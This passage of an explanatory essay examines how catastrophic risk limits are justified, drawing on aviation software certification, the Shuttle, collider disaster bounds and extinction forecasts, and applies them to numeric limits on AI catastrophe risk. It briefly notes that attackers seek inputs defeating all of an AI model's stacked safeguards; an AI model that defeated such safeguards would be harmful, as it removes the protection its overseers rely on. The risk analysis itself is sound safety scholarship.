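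The figure of 100 conditions comes from the certification of Concorde. When British regulators drew up the aircraft's safety standard in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. During certification, they found it impractical to add up every hazard to check this, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept this limit because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service, and it denies that the limit is a goal for the accident rate.

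It is much easier to check the total accident rate from flight experience than the share allotted to each failure condition. Airlines fly more than 50 million hours a year, so a rate of one accident in 10 million hours would mean about five a year worldwide, and a much higher rate would soon be obvious. Showing with 95% confidence that one failure condition meets its share would take three billion hours without an occurrence, or about 60 years of airline flying worldwide.

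### Why the limit is usable for hardware

Engineers can estimate hardware failure probabilities as low as one in a billion without observing such rare failures. Suppose a pump fails about once in 100,000 hours. Running 100 such pumps for 10,000 hours each, a little over a year, would produce about ten failures, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. If an aircraft has two of these pumps and needs only one, and if they fail independently, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is one in 10 billion.

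The calculation changes if a pump can fail unnoticed. If mechanics check the backup pump every 1,000 hours, it has on average a 0.5% chance of already being broken, and the chance of losing both pumps rises to about one in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. To get back to one in a billion, the mechanics would have to check it every 20 hours. The calculation therefore gives a maintenance schedule, and an inspector can check whether an airline follows it.

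The calculation is valid only if the pumps fail independently. The FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and with narrow exceptions no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The agency also acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit. But a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

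### Why testing cannot do the same for software

Software does not wear out, so any fault in a program is there from the start, and chance enters only through the inputs it receives. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, asked whether anyone could establish extremely low failure rates for life-critical software. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours, so to meet the target, its chance of failing on any one input must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

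The obvious test, running the program until it fails, would take too long. A program that just met the target would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. The first failure would take about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

One can also count hours without a failure, as in the surgeons' formula. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the hours needed to support claims of failure rates down to one in 100 million. The last row of the table below extends its figures to the aviation limit, and the last column adds the time ten copies would take.

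| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 34,000 years |

These hours count only if the software's future use resembles the test, and Ladkin and Littlewood interpret that condition strictly. In one of their examples, a company wants to use an operating system for a function that may fail at most once in 10 million hours, and it has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. That is more than twice what 99% confidence requires, but the statistics apply only if the new use has exactly the same distribution of inputs as the old one. A single new combination of inputs that switches the software into its maintenance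 mode could make it fail regularly. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working.

A second method uses the history of repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault and start again, and a "reliability growth model" estimates the final version's failure rate from the earlier decline. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Over six stages of repair, the chance that one of the programs would fail on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08%. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each further repair cuts the chance by a factor of about four. At that pace, testers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But the last few bugs would cause failures almost as rarely as the target allows.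 The 23rd would show up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. For the six programs, the estimates ranged from about 50,000 to 680,000 years.

Even these figures assume that the fitted line still holds 11 orders of magnitude below the last measurement. Slow systems are easier to test. If the first program needed only one input a minute and testers could run it 1,000 times faster than real time, finding its last bug would take 42 years.

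The third method applies redundancy, which works for pumps, to software. Three teams each write a program to the same specification, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each program fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about three in a trillion. At one input a second, that gives about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

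Engineers have reason to expect pumps to fail independently if the pumps are in different places with different power supplies. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and separate teams may misread the same sentence or make mistakes on the same difficult case. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by giving one million inputs to 27 versions of a program. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

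That experiment could detect the shared failures only because the programs were fairly unreliable. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together only about once in several billion hours. Even at the actual rate, a test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who then concluded that the versions were independent would claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Experiments therefore can't confirm independence at the level the claim needs, though they can refute it. Multiplying the failure chances of several safeguards on an AI model also assumes independence, and attackers will look for inputs that defeat all of them.

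### An even chance of lasting as long again

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed how much confidence a run without failures can justify.

Let λ be the program's unknown number of failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). Suppose that the prior belief about λ is proportional to e^(−*b*λ), where *b* is roughly the number of failure-free hours that the belief is worth before testing starts. If *b* is close to zero, belief is spread almost evenly over all rates, which is one way to express near ignorance. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by e^(−λ*t*), so belief is now proportional to e^(−(*b* + *t*)λ). Averaging the chance of surviving another *s* hours over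 this distribution gives

(*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *t* + *s*).

When *b* is near zero and *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on low failure rates, raises that chance to about 71%. Neither prior supports a claim about the next billion hours.

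For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, *b* + *t* must be a billion, and for a 95% chance it must be 19 billion. Testing ten copies for a year adds about 88,000 hours, less than 1/11,000 of the billion needed for an even chance, and the prior has to supply the rest. Ladkin (2005) concludes in *Taking Software Seriously* that testing can make someone confident in a rate of one failure in a million hours only if they were about that confident before testing.

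A prior could meet the limit of one in a billion per hour by giving substantial probability to the program having no dangerous faults at all. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure of this and thinks that otherwise the program fails once in a million hours. The chance of failure in the next hour is then one in 100 million, which is ten times the limit. Ten copies would have to run without failure for about 26 years to bring the estimate down to the limit. If the engineer began 99.9% sure, the estimate would meet the limit without any testing.

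The record of good software developers does not justify being 99.9% sure that a program has no dangerous faults. Ladkin reports that good developers delivered about one defect in 4,000 lines of code, and that the best company he knew of had got down to one in 25,000. At the best rate, a program of 100,000 lines would still contain about four defects, though most might be harmless. In IBM's records from 1975 to 1980, a third of users' reports of design errors concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years.

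### What certifiers did instead

Certifiers decided not to ask for a software failure probability. The FAA accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a planned set of steps for finding and correcting errors. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the steps must be. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178C, which assigns each program a level from E (failure has no effect on safety) to A (failure could be catastrophic). The FAA describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that the developer has met them. Level D has 26 objectives and level A has 71, many of which someone other than the programmer has to verify. At level A, for example, the tests must show that each condition in a decision (such as "wheels on the ground" and "throttle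 closed") can change the outcome by itself.

An inspector can check all of this. But the standard states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, so an aircraft's calculated figure of one in a billion generally covers the hardware and leaves out the software. A system that depends on both is therefore held to its limit partly by calculation and partly by required procedures. Frontier AI developers have made a similar substitution by adopting capability thresholds in place of direct limits on risk.

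The procedure depends on someone judging the severity correctly. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated this malfunction in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. The software did what its specification required, so more rigorous coding alone would not have prevented the crashes. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance. The FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

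Ladkin considers three ways of arguing that software is safe enough. Some organisations set a numeric target and try to show that they have met it, but when the target is much lower than one accident in a million hours, he and his colleagues look for mistakes in the argument and always find some. Others follow a prescribed development process, although nobody had shown that following one correlates reliably with the quality of the product. He prefers a third approach, in which developers use mathematical logic to eliminate whole classes of errors, then measure what they have achieved. But he thinks that this cannot support undemonstrable claims of extremely low failure rates either, and that it is best "simply to give them up."

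An analyst who leaves software out of the fault tree rather than estimate its reliability, however, in effect treats it as perfect. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with a probability of one in 100,000 and the backup with a probability of one in 100. Analysts often enter an absurdly low figure for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, which has almost the same effect as leaving it out and makes C look like the only problem worth fixing. If the evidence supports only one in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together one time in 10,000, ten times as often as C.

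Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also shows that quantification is sometimes possible. If the test inputs match those in real use, about 4.6 million tests without a failure justify 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a million uses. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. One that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million inputs, which the 32-core computer in his example could run through in under four hours. He concedes that the method will not suit every program. For software that runs continuously, an equivalent claim would need 4.6 million hours of testing, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

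Ladkin and Ashmore disagree less than they seem to, because Ladkin objects to claims of one in a billion and Ashmore defends claims of around one in a million. Certifiers could follow both by entering in the fault tree only software failure rates that tests can support. Many aircraft designs would then miss the limit on paper unless they had a backup that did not rely on software. Using tested rates would be more honest than implying a probability of zero, though it might push designers to replace good software with worse hardware. The case for the present practice is that aircraft certified under it have a good safety record over hundreds of millions of hours, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

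### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew far too seldom to build up a record like that. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

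Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure also differed. The manufacturer's engineers put it at one in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at one in 300. The managers the Marshall engineers reported to again claimed one in 100,000, while an independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman compared these figures with the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about one in 25 of which had failed. He thought one in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and a little under one in 100 might be possible with special care, but one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew and argued that, because the Shuttle did, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

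NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, or one in about 68 flights. At the engineers' rate of one in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39%. At the managers' rate, it is about one in a million. A 95% confidence interval for a constant rate runs from about one in 550 to one in 19. The engineers' rate is inside that interval, and the managers' rate is nearly 200 times smaller than its lower end.

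The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were weak evidence about which figure was right, favouring the managers' over the engineers' by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss of *Challenger* on the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000.

The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. In 2011 Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA published *Shuttle Risk Progression*, which applied the programme's final probabilistic risk assessment to its earlier flights. They estimated that the risk of losing the vehicle and crew was around one in ten for the early flights and about one in 90 by the end. The estimated risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, and it fell substantially only after NASA had learned from the two accidents what to fix. These estimates also come from a model, and the analysts knew about both accidents when they made them. If the risk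 had been one in ten, the chance of losing at most one vehicle in the first 25 flights would have been only 27%, so either NASA was lucky or the estimate is somewhat high.

Both the managers' and the engineers' figures were judgments, since neither group had seen a Shuttle lost. But the managers had started from what a crewed vehicle ought to achieve and presented the result as an estimate. Feynman suspected that they either wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or sincerely believed the figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers. The engineers had based theirs on the performance of similar rockets and on trouble with the parts. Some judgments are therefore better supported than others. Judgments can also be refuted, as the managers' was by the loss of two Shuttles, but this was possible because the true rate was high. If it had been one in 10,000,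 a programme of 135 flights would almost certainly have ended without a loss, and the managers and engineers could have gone on disagreeing indefinitely.

NASA could have learned more from what went wrong on successful flights. From the second flight onwards, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion, so its appearance showed that they did not understand the joint. A seal of this kind later failed on *Challenger*. If NASA had decided before the first launch that any unexplained erosion would count against its estimate, it would have had to revise the estimate or stop flying years before that accident. Feynman thought much better of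 the Shuttle's software, because an independent group tested it as an adversary of the programmers. But managers had suggested cutting back those tests because the software kept passing them.

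## Particle colliders and a catastrophe that leaves no record

Feynman could compare the Shuttle with earlier rockets, some of which had failed, but physicists judging in 1999 whether a new machine might destroy the Earth had no earlier cases to compare it with. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. After members of the public raised concerns, the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the possible disasters. Their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, discusses three.

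A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and could continue until it had converted the whole Earth. The four physicists thought theory alone excluded black holes and dangerous strangelets but could not give a compelling bound on vacuum decay. They therefore studied natural collisions to bound vacuum decay and to check their conclusion about strangelets.

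### Cosmic rays as earlier trials

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable with RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay could have reached us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. Since none of the natural collisions had triggered vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Counting only nuclei as heavy as gold raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

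The bound for strangelets comes from the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield the iron in its soil from cosmic rays. Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. On one set of assumptions, cosmic rays would have left about 2 × 10¹⁶ × *p* dangerous strangelets on the Moon over its lifetime. If that number were much larger than one, the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. Setting the number to one gives *p* = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions then gives a bound of one in 100,000 on the chance of making a dangerous strangelet during the collider's ten-year life.

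The surgeons' formula rests on the same reasoning, but the standard here is looser. If the risk were as high as the bound, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Requiring 95% confidence would raise the bound to three in 100,000. Assumptions about which collisions can make strangelets change the bound by far more than this factor of three. If lower-energy collisions can also make them, the bound falls to two in 100 billion. If only collisions of gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy can make them, the Moon's survival gives no bound.

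The Moon argument also has a loophole. Two beams meet head-on in RHIC, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a strangelet made there would fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits RHIC's risk to two in 100 million over ten years.

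This argument also fails if strangelets decay after, say, one second, because they would vanish long before a star formed. One made at RHIC would still have time to start consuming the Earth. Kent (2000) examined such ways around the bounds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Jaffe and colleagues found the necessary assumptions contrived, but admitted that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

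### What bound would be low enough

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this does not follow, because their bound allows for one expected dangerous strangelet in that time, which could mean about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) also criticised the first version of the Brookhaven review, which had said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 over ten years left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers then withdrew the phrase, tightened their calculation by a factor of ten and said that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable.

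Kent later guessed that the mistake came from assuming that, because the Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster so strongly, it also rules out much lower risks. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have received some 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its probability of survival would be e^(−10,000). But the exponent shrinks in proportion to the risk. At a risk of one in 10,000 it is only −1, which gives the Moon a 37% chance of surviving.

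To judge what bound would be acceptable, Kent multiplied the probability of catastrophe by the number of people alive, then about six billion. A risk of two in 100 million gives an expected 120 deaths. He argued that if society is at all averse to risk, this is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, and that nobody would have approved RHIC on those terms. De Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd".

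Kent also compared the collider's risk with that of nuclear waste. British policy did not accept more than a one-in-a-million risk per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Scaling this limit to the world's population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². A limit of one in 10,000 per year on human extinction from AI would be 100 billion times looser than the 10⁻¹⁵ limit. In a world of six billion people, it would allow an expected 600,000 deaths a year.

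Defenders of the looser limit could appeal to the benefits of AI. Kent accepts that benefits may justify a higher limit but insists they cannot make a risk negligible. The physicist Arthur Compton apparently accepted a higher limit for this reason during the Second World War. According to an interview published in 1959, he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as igniting the atmosphere, had exceeded three in a million, but the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made it up. Kent recommends that people agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the debate.

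### Survival as evidence

The argument about vacuum decay has a further problem, called observer selection, because nobody would have survived to observe a decay. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that vacuum decay typically sterilises a region of space every 10,000 years. All observers would still see a long, quiet past, because they could exist only in regions that had escaped so far. Their survival would therefore tell them little about their future risk.

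For most disasters, we can avoid the problem by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have not become black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay is different because the destruction travels at the speed of light, so nobody can see it coming.

Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by using the Earth's date of formation. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce habitable planets late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* after the Big Bang by e^(−*t*/τ), the chance that a region survives until *t* if the average time between catastrophes is τ. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big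 Bang. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only about 0.1% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause one, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that an asteroid or a strangelet destroys a planet only after it has formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a late planet has the same chance as an early one of lasting until observers evolve, so the rate can't be inferred from the Earth's formation date. This objection is sound for most disasters but largely doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would also destroy the gas from which later planets would have formed. Kent's more damaging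 objection is that, under conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis showed only that natural collisions were ten times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Even the original bound of 10⁻¹² is 1,000 times the limit he had derived from nuclear waste policy.

Researchers disagree about how much observer selection should change estimates in general. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives an example in which a giant volcanic eruption had an even chance of happening in the past million years, and humanity had a one in ten chance of surviving it. Of the worlds that still contain people, only one in 11 would have had the eruption. People who relied on the record from these worlds would put the eruption's probability at about 9% instead of 50%. If nobody could survive the eruption, no world that still contains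 people would have a record of one, whatever its true probability.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found a much smaller effect. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes gave humanity a one in 87,000 chance of extinction each year, it would have had only a 10% chance of surviving that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then modelled the possibility that early humans had to pass some further step, such as acquiring language, before anyone could study the question. In the simplest model, correcting for this weakened the bound by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step was. If extinction rates were high, the few species that survived to become observers would have done so unusually fast, so they would see a short past. The correction can be large only if observers need a nearly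 fixed length of time to appear, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) goes further and rejects the claim that observer selection biases estimates from the historical record.

For AI, it matters little whether our survival counts as evidence. Ten years without extinction favour a yearly risk of one in 10,000 over one in 100 by a factor of only 1.1 if it counts, and favour neither if it does not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also warn that their bound gives no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced.

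### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these bounds depends on a chain of reasoning that might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

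P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even when a report calls a disaster impossible, so that P(X|A) = 0, P(X) can still be above zero because the argument may be flawed.

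An argument can fail because of an error in its background theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

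Ord and colleagues also collected evidence on how often people make such errors.

| Evidence | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retract | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses that hospital staff get wrong | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results with errors in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
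| Spreadsheets in real use that contain errors | about 88% |

These rates measure different things. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding and transcription, and many would not change a conclusion, whereas retractions leave out serious errors that nobody notices. About 0.1% to 1% seems a reasonable minimum for the rate of serious flaws in published work, though the rate may be lower in physics than in medicine. Collider arguments have had flaws too. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection problem, and Kent's own paper overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two until he corrected it in 2015. The argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is far larger than the risk they calculated.

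When a report's figure is close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower, so almost any value of P(X|not A) will raise the total. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that one in a million is right brings the average to about one in 10 million.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues considered a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

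Physicists can reply that if one argument is flawed, the others can still hold. The LHC's safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Theory predicts that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would be as dangerous as the LHC's, yet the Earth has survived. If neutral, stable black holes could consume the Earth quickly, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failure and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. They are not fully independent because they share some of the same physics, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

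### The formula and a limit of one in 10,000

Suppose an AI developer argues that its systems cannot cause a catastrophe this year, but the chance of one is 1% if the argument is flawed. The developer meets a limit of one in 10,000 only if the argument is at least 99% likely to be sound, because 1% of 1% is one in 10,000. The required likelihood rises to 99.9% if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 10%, and falls to 90% if that chance is 0.1%. If the argument leaves a risk of one in 20,000 even when sound, that risk uses up half the limit, and the argument must be about 99.5% likely to be sound when the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1%.

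These demands are much milder than Kent's. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would require the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 10⁻¹², which no one could justify. A limit of one in 10,000 would allow that chance to be 10%. But 99% confidence is still a demanding standard for an argument about a new AI system. If the theory, model and calculations are equally reliable, each must be about 99.7% likely to be adequate. AI developers also lack what collider physicists have, an established theory under which a disaster would still be very unlikely if one safety argument failed.

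The collider debate shows that observations can bear on compliance with a numeric limit for at least some unprecedented harms, contrary to the second premise of the objection to such limits. No collider had ever destroyed a planet, but the Moon's survival was still evidence about the risk. Under the assumptions that gave the bound of one in 100,000, a risk of one in 10,000 over RHIC's life would mean about ten dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and only a one in 22,000 chance that the Moon would still exist. Critics also showed, by checking the logic and the assumptions, that several published claims were too confident.

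AI has no equivalent of the Moon, because AI systems don't occur in nature. Critics can still ask a developer for its values of P(not A) and P(X|not A) and show that it has no grounds for claiming a risk of one in a billion. Telling whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 is much harder, because the answer may depend entirely on P(X|not A), a credence about what happens if the best available argument is wrong.

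## Forecasting human extinction when no forecast can be scored

If the risk from AI comes down to credences, it matters whose credences people use. The largest attempt to collect them for human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it recruited two groups: experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The term "superforecaster" comes from an earlier contest organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The winning team recruited thousands of volunteers and each year gave the name to its top 2%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

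The tournament's 89 experts and 80 superforecasters refined their forecasts with teammates over four stages and wrote out their reasons. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

A limit of one in 10,000 a year allows a total risk of about 0.78% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so one of the two medians is above the limit and the other is below it. The table shows the tournament's figures as yearly averages, assuming the risk is constant over each period. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

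| Forecast of harm from AI | Probability | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, extinction by 2100, upper quartile | 12% | 1 in 610 |
| AI experts, extinction by 2100, median | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI experts, extinction by 2100, lower quartile | 0.25% | 1 in 31,000 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100, median | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100, median | 2.13% | 1 in 3,600 |
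| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2030, median | 0.01% | 1 in 80,000 |

The world meets the limit by the superforecasters' figures if the limit covers only extinction. If it also covers catastrophes, the world meets it until 2030 but exceeds it on average over the century. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates runs from about a third of the limit to 16 times the limit. Using credences to test compliance would require some way to tell which of these forecasters to believe.

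### Why nobody can grade the forecasts

With ordinary questions, we can wait and see who was right. Suppose Maria and Tom forecast the same ten events, of which one happens. Maria gives every event 10%. Tom gives 50% to two of them, including the one that happens, and 0% to the other eight. Both are perfectly calibrated, since one in ten of Maria's 10% events happened and one in two of Tom's 50% events did. But Tom knew more about which event to expect.

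A scoring rule rewards that knowledge as well as calibration. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Maria scores 0.01 on each of nine events and 0.81 on the tenth, an average of 0.09. Tom scores 0.25 on two events and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.05.

The rule also makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster's real credence is *q* and she reports *p*, she expects a score of

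*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it fails to do so for extinction because nobody is left to receive a bad score. A forecaster can only be scored if humanity survives, and her score is then *p*², where *p* is the probability she gave to extinction. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. Even if forecasters report honestly, survival provides almost no evidence about whose forecast was better. If humanity reaches 2100, the experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001, but the observation will favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.03.

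Calibration can't test an extinction forecast either, because it is measured over many forecasts. One could pool a person's 3% forecasts about extinction, elections, epidemics and wars, but extinction would be a single item in the pool, and no one could ever record it as having happened. Critics also argue that no feasible track record could show that forecasts of such small probabilities are reliable.

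*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, reports that for total extinction risk, and for the risk from each of AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes, between five and eight superforecasters answered exactly zero. Zero is hard to defend as a credence, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it.

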